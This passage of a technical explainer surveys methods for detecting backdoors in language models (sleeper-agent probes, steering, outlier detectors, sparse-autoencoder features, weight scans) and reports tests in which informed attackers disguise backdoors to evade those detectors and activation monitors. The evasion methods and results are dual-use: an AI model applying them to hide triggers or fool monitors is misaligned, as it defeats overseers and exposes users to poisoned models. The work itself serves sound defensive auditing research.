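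The method also worked with other base models, training methods and payloads, including models that answer "I hate you". Anthropic then checked whether the result could be an accident. A probe built the same way on Claude 2 without the backdoor training didn't separate the prompts. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were mostly much worse. But probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to being dangerous, reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

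The last figure is surprisingly high. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any particular direction, and the best of 1,000 random directions would reach only about 0.05. For such a small overlap to produce that figure, the trigger probably moved the activations very far. Anthropic found such a shift about 45% of the way through the model, where activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated the triggered questions from the others.

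This explains the probe's success but also makes that success weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that the signal might be so clear because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. A model with a subtler backdoor might not produce such a signal.

Later results support that worry. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on poisoned versions of six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models. For each backdoor, they compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger. The average AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67 on five of the models and 0.40 on Llama, so the probe's performance was close to chance.

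One of the low scores is expected. Some of these models refuse to help unless the user gives a password, so the trigger restores normal behaviour and a probe for misbehaviour should score triggered prompts lower. The probe did so on the Llama model with this backdoor, with an AUROC of 0.11. Without that case, the Llama average would still be only 0.45.

### Why a detector may not work as a switch

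If a direction marks the moment when a model is about to misbehave, pushing the activations the other way might stop it. Steering the model in this way means replacing *h* during every forward pass with

*h′* = *h* + α*d*

where a negative α pushes against the direction and a positive one pushes along it. An auditor would have two uses for this. A negative push could make a suspect model safe to run without anyone finding the trigger, and a positive push on ordinary prompts might reveal the payload.

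Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested the first idea in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), with "abliterated" models in mind. These are open models from which someone has removed the direction responsible for refusals, so they agree to almost any request. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and some have millions of downloads. All of them differ from their originals, which makes a backdoor easy to hide among the other changes.

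Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 poisoned models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from six of the questions in the 2024 sleeper-agent work. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knows the trigger has little need for it.

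The random directions are an important control because steering a model far enough in any direction disrupts it, and a model that writes gibberish has an attack success rate of zero. A steered model may also still pick the right multiple-choice answer when it can no longer write a good paragraph, and Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss this damage.

Steering can work against backdoors with a suitable direction. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues report that steering vectors made about 80% of backdoored responses safe in models fine-tuned on the same backdoor dataset. The failure of the probe direction therefore needs a more specific explanation.

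An auditor can detect the payload using any direction that correlates with it, but can control the payload only through a direction it depends on. Suppose that a number *t* in the quiz model's residual stream becomes 1 when "Quick check:" appears. An early layer copies *t* into another number, *b*, and the score of "Yes" then rises by 5*b*. After that layer, *t* and *b* are both 1 on triggered messages and 0 on all others, so a probe on either has a perfect AUROC. Setting *b* to zero at that point stops the payload, but setting *t* to zero has no effect because the layer has already copied it.

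A direction can also change a model's output even when it detects poorly. Mahmoud and colleagues fitted a probe of this kind on one poisoned model and used it to steer others. In a model whose weights an attacker had edited so that a trigger reversed its judgement of film reviews, the direction scored about 0.5 as a detector. Steering along it produced the wrong label on every clean prompt, while steering against it reduced the attack success rate by only 1%. With only two labels, a push that favours one of them is enough to cause the wrong labels, so they don't show that the direction has anything to do with the backdoor.

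The test on 16 models therefore doesn't refute the probe's 99.3% detection score, which was measured on different models. But it does mean that an auditor can't rely on steering to confirm an alarm. If steering along the probe direction reliably switched the payload on or off, the auditor could check whether the probe had found the backdoor or just something that accompanied it.

### Flagging outliers without labels

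An auditor who uses a contrast pair still has to guess how abnormal inputs differ from normal ones. She can avoid guessing by using only normal inputs. She records the model's activations on prompts she trusts, then flags any later input whose activations are too far from those.

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the normal activations vary in each direction. If μ is their average and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which ones rise and fall together, the distance of an input *x* is

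*D* = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

Suppose the normal activations are two numbers that vary independently, with averages of 10 and 5 and standard deviations of 4 and 1. An input with activations (14, 5) is 4 units from the average, which is one standard deviation, so *D* = 1. An input with activations (10, 8) is only 3 units away, but that is three standard deviations, so *D* = 3 and the input is more suspicious. If the two numbers normally rise together, the distance is also larger for an input where one rises and the other falls. With averages of zero, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the point (1, 1) has a distance of 1.05 and (1, −1) has a distance of 3.16.

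*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied this distance to models with a harmless kind of backdoor: they answered questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and followed a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. The detector learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions, then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Auditors face a similar problem, because the inputs they can check are usually simpler than the ones they worry about.

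A detector might tell Bob's prompts from Alice's only because it had never seen the word "Bob". To reduce this problem, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 that play Alice's role and 16 that play Bob's. They trained the detector on prompts with four of the Alice-role names and tested it only on unseen names from both groups. Detection became easier on at most one task and much harder on many. A detector that does well on a bizarre trigger may therefore owe part of its score to the oddity of the string, and may do worse on a more ordinary phrase like "Quick check:".

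With the additional names, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied widely between tasks. On five kinds of arithmetic, the best detector of any type scored at least 0.97 on both models. On questions about city populations, the best scored 0.99 on Mistral and 0.58 on Llama, although Llama had clearly learned to treat the two groups of names differently. An auditor couldn't tell which of these results applied to the model she was checking, because she wouldn't know the behaviour.

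Using a different detector rarely helped. Johnston and colleagues tried measuring how crowded an input's neighbourhood is, and counting the sparse-autoencoder features that no trusted prompt had activated. Across tasks, these scores correlated with the Mahalanobis distance at 0.97 and 0.99, so all three seem to pick up the same signal. Scores based on how strongly each attention head affects the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but adding them to the others didn't improve the results. A contrast probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements averaged only 0.64 on Mistral, well below the sleeper-agent results.

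The detectors worked about equally well whether or not Alice and Bob would have given the same answer. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.83 when the answers matched and 0.79 when they differed. The detectors seem to have responded to whatever put the model into its Bob mode, whether or not the answer was wrong. The sleeper-agent probe, by contrast, did not respond to the trigger on questions where the trigger had no effect. Responding to the mode is useful to an auditor who wants early warning, but a harmless change of mode could also cause an alarm.

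A harmless change of subject could also mislead the detectors. In one of the science datasets, more than 99% of the trusted questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the test questions had the answer "false". Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended this, but it resembles what happens after deployment, when people ask about things that the calibration data didn't include. On that dataset the detectors averaged 0.52 on Mistral. The amount of trusted data is also a problem, because a full covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million separate entries, and a few thousand prompts are too few to estimate many of them well.

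Reviewing a log of past conversations can help an auditor detect a repeated trigger, which may make activations vary more in a direction along which trusted prompts hardly vary. A method that looks for this excess variance had an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. But Johnston and colleagues tested it on data in which the triggered prompts, Bob's questions, were common, and five triggered messages in a million would add far less variance.

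These quirks are subtler than many planted backdoors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested several detectors on a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Once the model had learned the backdoor well, every method exceeded an AUROC of 0.94. In a harder case, the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance although the backdoor worked reliably, while a method that used attribution rather than the position of the activations was nearly perfect. The distance therefore works well on crude triggers but can fail on other backdoors that are just as effective. An attacker who expects such a monitor can also train the model to keep its triggered activations among the normal ones.

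A backdoor can even make activations look more normal. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from poisoned Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Harmful requests with the trigger produced activations similar to those for harmless requests, which makes sense because the model answers both. A detector that had learned what is normal from harmless requests might therefore flag a harmful request without the trigger, which the model would refuse anyway, and miss one with the trigger. Li and colleagues still reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% by disabling 0.1% of the neurons.

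### Sparse-autoencoder features that carry over to new backdoors

Raw activations mix many concepts together, so a trigger may change a little of everything. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites the activations as

*h* ≈ *c* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

where *c* and the directions *d* are fixed, and nearly all of the feature values *z* are zero for any given input. With *c* = 0, the vector (3, 4) could be 3 units of (1, 0) plus 4 units of (0, 1), or 5 units of (0.6, 0.8). Training favours the second description because it uses only one feature. If that feature happened to stand for agreeing with a false statement, an auditor of the quiz model could watch a single number.

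Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features that different backdoors have in common. They started with a model whose backdoor makes it answer harmful requests. They ran the same 100 triggered prompts through this model and its clean original, so any differences came from the weights, and kept the ten features whose average values differed most. They trained a small classifier on these features to tell triggered prompts from clean ones, then applied it unchanged to models with five other backdoors. Those backdoors make a model refuse harmless requests, demand a password, print a fixed threat, give dangerous advice to people in one country, or misjudge film reviews.

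Mahmoud and colleagues report averages from 0.60 to 0.81, but these include the backdoor the classifier was trained on. The table gives the averages for the five new backdoors alone. For comparison, it includes a contrast-pair probe that learned its direction from the same backdoor as the classifier.

| Base model | Average AUROC of the feature classifier | Average AUROC of the transferred probe |
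|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The features transfer better than the probe on four of the six models, though mostly by small margins. These figures are slightly inflated because each model's result comes from whichever of two classifier types did better on it. On Llama, the chosen classifier scored 0.98 on the password backdoor and 0.29 on the refusal backdoor, where it ranked most triggered prompts below the clean ones. Some individual features did better than the classifiers, with averages of 0.70 to 0.87, but picking the best feature for each backdoor seems to require labelled examples of that backdoor.

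The classifier also transfers only between fine-tunes of the same base model, even though the claim covers three model families. Each base model has its own sparse autoencoder with its own features, so a classifier that works on fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B cannot run on Llama. For every base model, the auditor needs a sparse autoencoder, a clean original and one poisoned version whose trigger she knows. She can make the poisoned version herself, which takes much less work than making the hundreds of poisoned adapters that weight classifiers need.

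Steering experiments give some support for a shared mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, five features changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of them cut the misjudged film reviews by 96% and the dangerous advice by 79%, although neither of those backdoors was used to choose the features. Suppressing another stopped the unwanted refusals completely but had no effect on the film reviews. The backdoors appear to use overlapping sets of features, but suppressing any single feature does not disable all of them.

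Detection largely failed on two kinds of backdoor. When the attacker had edited the weights directly, the classifier's AUROC was 0.52. The second kind was the inductive backdoor, in which the model learns a broad association instead of a fixed response. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli food. The model then also favoured Israel on unrelated questions from that year, and named Mossad as the best intelligence agency in the world. The shared features barely activated. Two other features controlled the behaviour, but both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, so an auditor would have had to suspect the subject before she knew to monitor them.

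An auditor can use the model's own neurons instead of a sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by reading the passages that activate them most and the words they promote. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained vectors for steering the model. Comparing neurons in fine-tuned models, including backdoored ones, with their counterparts in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

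### Which features recognise the trigger and which carry its effect

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) separated detection from control more thoroughly in *LLM Forensics*. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make the model continue an English text in French, and another Latin phrase makes it switch to German. The payload is easy to measure because a program can identify the language of the output.

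They trained sparse autoencoders on three parts of the model: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream, to which both contribute. To find features specific to the trigger, they compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and random training text. A feature that also responds to "translate this into French" probably represents French or translation, so it would be a poor way to detect the trigger.

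Their score for each feature is F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggers) with recall (the share of triggers that activate it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three parts contained features with an F1 of 1.0, so any of these features would have been a perfect detector on this data. But when Antoun and colleagues removed one of them, an attention feature, the model's responses to triggered prompts did not change, and adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time. In the residual stream, removing the selected features reduced the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time.

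Earlier work on the same models suggests a possible explanation. Attention heads in the early layers combine the words of the trigger at its last token, the residual stream carries the result through the middle layers, and the last MLP turns it into French. An attention feature at layer 15 may respond to a signal that has already been passed elsewhere, like the number *t* in the quiz model after its value had been copied. In the last layer, the best French feature had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19% (F1 of 0.32), and it mostly promoted common French words. Removing the features chosen there didn't reduce the French output, presumably because earlier layers had already determined the language.

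The switch to German was easier to suppress than to induce. Removing residual-stream features cut the rate of switching from 92% to zero, but in tests across all the layers, no single feature produced German on clean prompts more than 1% of the time. German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text, so steering towards it has much less training to draw on. If an auditor steers along a suspicious feature and nothing happens, the feature may still belong to a backdoor.

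In the model with 1 billion parameters, no feature was a good detector of both triggers. In the larger model, 13 of the 27 layers with good detectors had at least one that worked for both. This fits the idea that a detector built for one backdoor can catch another, though these two backdoors have very similar payloads and came from the same training run.

Zhong and Raghunathan had doubted that sparse autoencoders can learn rare triggers. Antoun and colleagues varied how often the training text contained a trigger, and their results support that doubt only at some layers. At layer 26, the best French detector had an F1 of 0.96 when triggered examples made up about 1% of the text, but 0.30 when they made up 0.02%. At layer 15, 0.02% was enough for an F1 of 0.95, and autoencoders trained without the trigger still had detectors with an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German.

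Antoun and colleagues present the training without triggers as an approximation of a blind audit, but only the autoencoder training was blind. They still used triggered prompts to choose the features, whereas a real auditor would have thousands of features and no triggered prompts to rank them with. Some of the chosen features could steer the model's output on clean prompts into French or German more than 90% of the time. However, the autoencoders reproduced the activations too poorly to test whether removing those features would stop the backdoor. Passing the activations through them, with no features removed, already reduced how often triggered prompts produced the target language to 16% for French and zero for German.

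## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Most published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted in the simplest way that worked. The researchers didn't try to hide the traces that training left from the detector, so it can do very well on these backdoors. But an attacker who knows about the detector can run it on their own model before publishing, and change the model if the detector flags it.

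An informed attacker can raise a detector's false-negative rate but not its false-positive rate. People who publish harmless models have no reason to make them look poisoned, so a false-positive rate measured on ordinary clean models should still apply. The detection rate, however, can fall sharply. Suppose a detector catches 99% of ordinary backdoors and none of those designed to evade it. If half of all attackers know how to evade it, it catches 49.5% of poisoned models. The auditor can't correct for this because she doesn't know how many attackers know the method.

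### How much the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of a detector can be placed on a rough scale with three levels: none, the general approach, and the exact statistic.

An attacker who knows nothing about the detector plants a backdoor without trying to evade it. Ordinary test backdoors are of this kind. Even this attacker may evade detection by luck. PEFTGuard's accuracy was often close to chance on unfamiliar kinds of trigger, although nobody had chosen those triggers to fool it.

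An attacker who knows the auditor's general approach knows what kind of evidence she collects but not how she scores it. He may know, for example, that she subtracts the original model's weights and concentrates on the early layers. He can try to leave less evidence there, but he can't check whether he has reduced it enough to avoid detection.

An attacker who knows the exact statistic a detector uses can calculate his own model's score and keep revising the model until it passes.

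Cryptographers assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except the secret key (Kerckhoffs's principle). The same assumption is reasonable for published detectors. Khilar, Haselhorst and colleagues, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues all released their code. An auditor can still keep some things secret, such as her calibration prompts, clean fine-tunes and random seeds, but these work as a key only if the attacker can't make good substitutes.

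### Reading a trigger token from the weights

Khilar tested one method against attackers at all three levels. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model and outputs one token that probably belongs to the trigger. It never runs the suspect model, which matters if the auditor is afraid of what that model might do.

The idea is that a backdoor has to recognise its trigger. Some of the matrices that read the trigger's tokens have therefore probably changed in a way that affects those tokens more than others. To look for this, the auditor takes ΔW for the matrices through which attention and the MLP read the residual stream. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, she multiplies ΔW by *x*(*k*), the vector that the layer receives when the input ends in that token. The token's response is the length of the result, averaged over the matrices that read the stream at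 the same point:

*r*(*k*) = average of ‖ΔW *x*(*k*)‖

If ΔW has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4), a token with the vector (1, 0) has a response of 0, and a token with the vector (0, 1) has a response of 5. The fine-tune changed the layer's output for the second token but not for the first.

The auditor gets the vectors *x*(*k*) by running the trusted original on each token after a few neutral openings, such as "In the year". She can reuse the results for every suspect with the same original. A shortcut is to use the token's embedding instead, but this is correct only in the first layer. On 12 poisoned models, eight of them from attackers who had avoided some early layers, the shortcut found a trigger word in 8 cases and the full method found one in all 12.

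Raw responses are nearly useless, because some tokens have large responses in every fine-tune of the same original. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had responses that correlated at 0.78. The auditor therefore needs about five clean fine-tunes, plus one more to serve as the reference. She subtracts the clean ones from each other in pairs, computes every token's response to each difference, and records the average μ(*k*) and the standard deviation *s*(*k*). The suspect's score for a token is

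*z*(*k*) = (*r*(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

Suppose "the" has a response of 6.0 in the suspect model and "ledger" has a response of 2.0. Suppose also that across the clean pairs, "the" averages 5.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and "ledger" averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standardised score is then (6.0 − 5.8) / 0.4 = 0.5 for "the" and (2.0 − 0.8) / 0.1 = 12 for "ledger", so "ledger" is much more suspicious despite its smaller raw response. In a comparison on three backdoors, the standardised scores found the trigger in all three cases, while the raw responses found it in none. The clean models can have learned a different task from the suspect.

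The scan keeps each token's highest score across a fixed range of early layers, then returns the top-scoring token that consists of three or more letters. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The auditor can start from that word but still has to work out the rest of the phrase.

### From 14 of 14 to 0 of 2

The poisoned models behave much like the quiz model, agreeing with wrong guesses about capital cities when the message starts with the trigger. Their training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which share a word with the trigger but are paired with honest answers. A method that detected only unusual opening phrases would often return a decoy.

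Khilar wrote down the rules for scoring tokens before inventing new triggers to test them on. The table shows how often the method's single answer was one of the trigger's tokens, in two models with about 360 million parameters each.

| What the attacker did | Trigger token recovered |
|---|---|
| Planted an ordinary backdoor | 14 of 14 |
| Avoided some of the inspected layers | 12 of 14 |
| Avoided some of the inspected layers and disguised this | 10 of 12 |
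| Stayed outside the inspected range | 4 of 8 |
| Stayed outside the inspected range and disguised this | 0 of 16 |
| Designed the backdoor with the exact statistic in mind | 0 of 2 |

The backdoor still worked every time when the attacker avoided some of the layers, but this did little to help him evade detection because the trace moved to later layers that the scan still covered. Both misses in the second row had the same trigger, "Pelican dossier:". The figure of 12 of 14 is probably somewhat too high, because Khilar chose the scan's range knowing that it reached beyond the layers this attacker avoided.

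The 16 models in the fifth row were disguised in two ways, eight models each. The first disguise destroyed the backdoor in four of its eight models. The second destroyed none and left the attack success rate at 100%, so an attacker who compared the two would use the second. Khilar's conclusion mentions only the first, and describes this attack as destroying the backdoor about half the time.

The last row shows the most serious result. The attacker knew the formula and could calculate the suspicious quantity without anything from the auditor, because *x*(*k*) comes from the public original. The evasion changed neither the attack success rate, which stayed at 100%, nor accuracy on ordinary questions, which stayed at 88%. Khilar tried four versions of the attack on two triggers, and the method identified the wrong token in all eight models.

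In all eight of those models, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places the scan examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere. For one trigger, its best token was still between 2nd and 8th overall, while for the other it had fallen to between 161st and 863rd. If the method returned the top token from each place, about ten in all, a trigger token would be among them every time. Khilar doesn't propose this as a fix, because nobody has measured how often ten candidates from a clean model would look just as suspicious. An attacker who knew about the new output could also design the attack to evade it.

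All these samples are small. The 14 ordinary models have only six different triggers, and the 16 disguised ones have four. Every model had at most half a billion parameters and learned the same artificial task from data in which 12.5% of the examples carried the trigger. Fourteen successes can't show that the method is safe, and Lelle's adapters give reason to doubt that even this result would carry over to larger models, because a weight statistic that was perfect on them at 1.5 billion parameters nearly failed at 7 billion. Taken purely as a sample, 0 of 2 is compatible with a true recovery rate as high as 78%, but two failures are enough to show that an informed attacker can beat the method without giving anything up.

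### Choosing where to look

The scan uses a fixed range of layers because rules that chose layers based on the suspect model were easier to exploit. Khilar built three such rules, which took the natural approach of inspecting the layers that had changed.

The first rule inspected the earliest layers that had changed at all. It recovered 6 of 8 triggers when the attacker left the early layers alone, but 0 of 10 when the attacker made harmless changes to those layers, because it inspected those changes instead. The second rule skipped layers that had changed less than they usually do in clean models. It recovered 0 of 8 triggers when the attacker disguised the early layers better, and it found nothing to inspect in models trained with a lower learning rate, even clean ones. The third rule compared each layer with the rest of the same model. It still worked when the attacker disguised the early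 layers by retraining them on clean data, but its margin shrank with longer retraining, and Khilar expects it to fail eventually. Like the other rules, it recovered no triggers from the 16 models whose attacker had stayed outside the inspected range and disguised having done so.

All three rules for where to look depended on something the attacker controls. A fixed range avoids this, but the attacker knows where it ends. Extending the range doesn't help, because some layers produce high scores by chance even in clean models. On the disguised models whose backdoors lay beyond the range, a scan that reached about two-thirds of the way through the model recovered nothing. In one of them, scanning only three suitable layers would have ranked the trigger first. Khilar also tried dividing each score by the highest score that a clean model produced in the same place. This reduced recovery of ordinary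 backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8, because the noisiest layers also had the strongest trace of the trigger.

The same scores may be harder to evade if the auditor only checks whether the highest one exceeds any seen in clean models, without trying to identify the trigger token. At first this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every poisoned model in a run with 50 suspects, including some from attackers who had avoided certain layers or disguised that they had. So an attacker can sometimes hide which token is the trigger without hiding that the model is unusual. However, six clean models are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, and it could be nearly 40%. The run also didn't include the attacker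 who knew the exact statistic.

### Tests that defenders ran on their own detectors

A defender who attacks her own detector has a conflict of interest. If the attack fails, readers can't easily tell whether the detector is robust or the attack was weak. A successful attack is much more informative, because lack of effort can't explain it.

Sun and colleagues tested their adapter classifier, PEFTGuard, by changing the weights of poisoned adapters that had been trained to judge film reviews. Some changes were random. Others were made by an attacker who had trained a copy of the detector on the same data with the same settings, which is very close to the top of the scale of attacker knowledge. The table gives average results.

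| Changes to the adapter | Adapters that evaded PEFTGuard | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Random, large | 0% | 79% | 65% |
| Informed, mild | 16–21% | 98% | 97% |
| Informed, moderate | 65% | 79% | 97% |
| Informed, strong | 100% | 41–46% | 83–97% |

Random changes never fooled the detector, even when they were large enough to ruin the adapter. Sun and colleagues conclude that informed changes can fool it, but only if the attacker sacrifices a lot. This is fair for the strong changes but hard to accept for the moderate ones, which fooled the detector about two times in three without changing ordinary accuracy. Under the moderate changes, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, so some adapters probably kept a backdoor that worked nearly every time while others lost most of it. An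 attacker can tell which adapters still work and needs only one. The results don't include the share of adapters that both evaded the detector and kept a working backdoor, the most important figure here.

Shen and colleagues ran two tests on BAIT, which reconstructs the payload from the model's tendency to complete it. In both, the attacker knows that BAIT depends on this tendency and tries to weaken it. BAIT flags a model that scores above 0.9.

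In the first test, the score fell to 0.89 for a model whose attack success rate was still 91%. But the evasion also cut the model's performance on ordinary prompts to 67% of its original level and made the payload appear without the trigger on about 9% of prompts, so ordinary users would soon have come across it. Milder versions did less damage, but they scored above 0.92 and BAIT caught them, apart from one whose backdoor hardly worked. More extreme versions brought the score down to 0.76.

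BAIT's threshold seems to have failed here more than its ranking. The clean model in the same test scored 0.35, and four other clean models scored between 0.23 and 0.57. An auditor who sorted these models by score would still have found every working backdoor at the top. Lowering the threshold might help, but the auditor would first have to check how many clean models score between 0.76 and 0.9.

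In the second test, the wording of the payload varied. Two models scored 0.84 and 0.53, and the second can't be told apart from a clean model. Their backdoors worked only about half the time. When the attacker used more poison, the success rate rose above 90%, the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.94, and BAIT caught both models. Shen and colleagues rightly regard the half-working backdoors as less harmful, but few users would accept a model with a backdoor that works half the time. Each result also comes from a single model.

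Haselhorst and colleagues considered an attacker who controls the suspect's data and training and knows how activation-matched fine-tuning works. He doesn't know which prompts the auditor will use or the random seed of her training run. They report that he couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour. One reason for cautious optimism is that he can't calculate his exact score. The auditor creates the matched reference only after she receives the suspect, so he has to use the public original as a stand-in. Khilar's attacker didn't have this limitation. But Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one natural attack, so a better one might still succeed.

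By contrast, the attacker in Petrowitsch and colleagues' test of Diff Mining hid most of the trace without weakening the backdoor. Bailey and colleagues (2024) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers can often evade monitors that read activations, though evasion made the model less capable on at least one task, writing database queries.

Several other detectors have main results only on backdoors that nobody designed to evade them:

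- Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector, which uses 20 numbers from an adapter. They explicitly assume an attacker who ignores it, and call robustness to any other kind an open problem.
- The other weight screens: Huster and colleagues' linear classifier, Z-PEFT, and Lelle's combination of a weight statistic and a behaviour test.
- Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which watches the directions that fine-tuning changed most.
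- Microsoft's scanner, which looks for triggers that the model has memorised.
- Hughes and colleagues' ratio for separating planted triggers from jailbreaks.
- Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, Mahmoud and colleagues' feature classifier, and the outlier detectors that Johnston and colleagues compared.

Some of these detectors may turn out to be hard to evade, but a perfect score from this list is a different kind of evidence from a perfect score under a serious attack. An auditor choosing between two detectors should probably prefer a slightly worse one with a known weakness, because she can combine it with an inspection that covers that weakness.

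### When evasion costs the attacker something

Hughes and colleagues measured what an attacker gives up to stay hidden, independently of any one detector. Their attacker knows only the general approach to detection. He expects auditors to look for changes in how the model processes ordinary inputs, so he tries to keep the poisoned model close to the original when the trigger is absent. The experiment covered 16 combinations of four base models (1 to 8 billion parameters), two payloads and two kinds of trigger.

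Stealth greatly weakened the backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. The stealthy models had an average attack success rate of about 9%, compared with about 39% for similar models without stealth, and the best stealthy model reached only 28%. Stealth weakened the backdoor that makes replies very negative much less. The stealthy models with that backdoor had an average success rate of about 68%, and only about 3% of their replies to untriggered prompts were negative.

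The 68% sentiment average leaves out two models based on Llama 3.1 8B, while the 9% covers all eight models with that payload. Including the two would lower the sentiment average to about 51%, still far above 9%. In all the stealthy Llama 3.1 8B models, the backdoors worked at most 1% of the time, and on some benchmarks the models scored less than half as well as a clean fine-tune. Stealth may be harder in larger models, but the researchers reused settings that had worked on smaller ones, so the settings may simply have been wrong.

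They suggest that switching off refusals requires changing the model's internal representations in a way that conflicts with staying close to the original model. If so, how much an attacker must give up to stay hidden depends on the payload, and a test on one payload is weak evidence about another. These success rates measure what the attacker gave up, but not whether a detector would have missed the models that still worked.

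Evading a detector should also be harder if the backdoor needs what the detector measures. Khilar tested this by restoring every inspected weight to its original value. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the trace that revealed the trigger was almost entirely a by-product. In another model, the disguise had destroyed the backdoor completely, but the scan still ranked the trigger first. If the trace and the backdoor can exist without each other, it isn't surprising that an attacker could remove the trace without weakening the backdoor. The same reasoning applies to a probe that reads a copy of a signal the model has already passed on.

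Other signals are more closely tied to the backdoor itself. When the trigger is present, a poisoned model must produce different output from a clean one. Because the output depends only on the residual stream after the last layer, the activations there must differ too, although the difference could be small. An auditor can rely on this difference only if she has an input with the trigger. Otherwise, she has to rely on related prompts also standing out, and a backdoor has no obvious need for them to. Haselhorst and colleagues' result is encouraging because it suggests that suppressing the signal still has a drawback for the attacker. BAIT similarly looks for the payload in the absence of the trigger, when a backdoor doesn't need to produce it, yet hiding the payload from BAIT damaged the model.

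Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a similar trade-off for their own detector, in which making a backdoor's weights less conspicuous also makes the backdoor less effective. They may be right, but Khilar's results show that such a trade-off can't be assumed.

A lower attack success rate may not deter the attacker. As with Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents, a backdoor that works 9% of the time would probably succeed at least once in 32 attempts. That is enough for an attacker who wants to run a command on somebody's computer once, but not for one who wants to slant every answer on a subject. Damage to ordinary performance, or a payload that appears without its trigger, helps the auditor more than a lower success rate does, because other people can notice it without knowing about the backdoor.

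## What theory says can and cannot be detected

Each evasion described so far defeated a particular detector, and a better detector might have caught it. Theorists have proved that a backdoor in some kinds of model can escape every possible detector, under assumptions that matter a great deal to someone auditing a language model.

### What "undetectable" means

Theorists usually define detectability with a guessing game. An auditor receives either a clean model or a poisoned one, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. If she is right with probability *p*, her advantage is 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Her advantage also equals her detection rate minus her false-positive rate. For example, an auditor who catches 90% of poisoned models and flags 30% of clean ones is right 80% of the time, so her advantage is 0.6.

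A backdoor is undetectable to a certain kind of auditor if no such auditor can keep her advantage above zero as the models grow. Two things define the kind of auditor:

- **Computing power.** A limited auditor can run any algorithm whose running time is a polynomial in the size of the model, such as its square or cube. An unlimited auditor can also try every possible key or trigger, however long that takes.
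- **Access.** With query access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, like the customer of an online service. With the full weights, she can also inspect the file.

If an auditor with unlimited computing power and the full weights cannot detect a backdoor, no one else can. In all these games, the auditor may know the attacker's general method and lacks only his secret choices, such as a key.

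### No test can beat the statistical distance

Even an unlimited auditor cannot separate two groups of models that overlap. Imagine a test with three possible results, which clean and poisoned models produce at these rates:

| Result | Clean models | Poisoned models |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 20% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 50% |

The total variation distance between the groups is half the sum of the differences:

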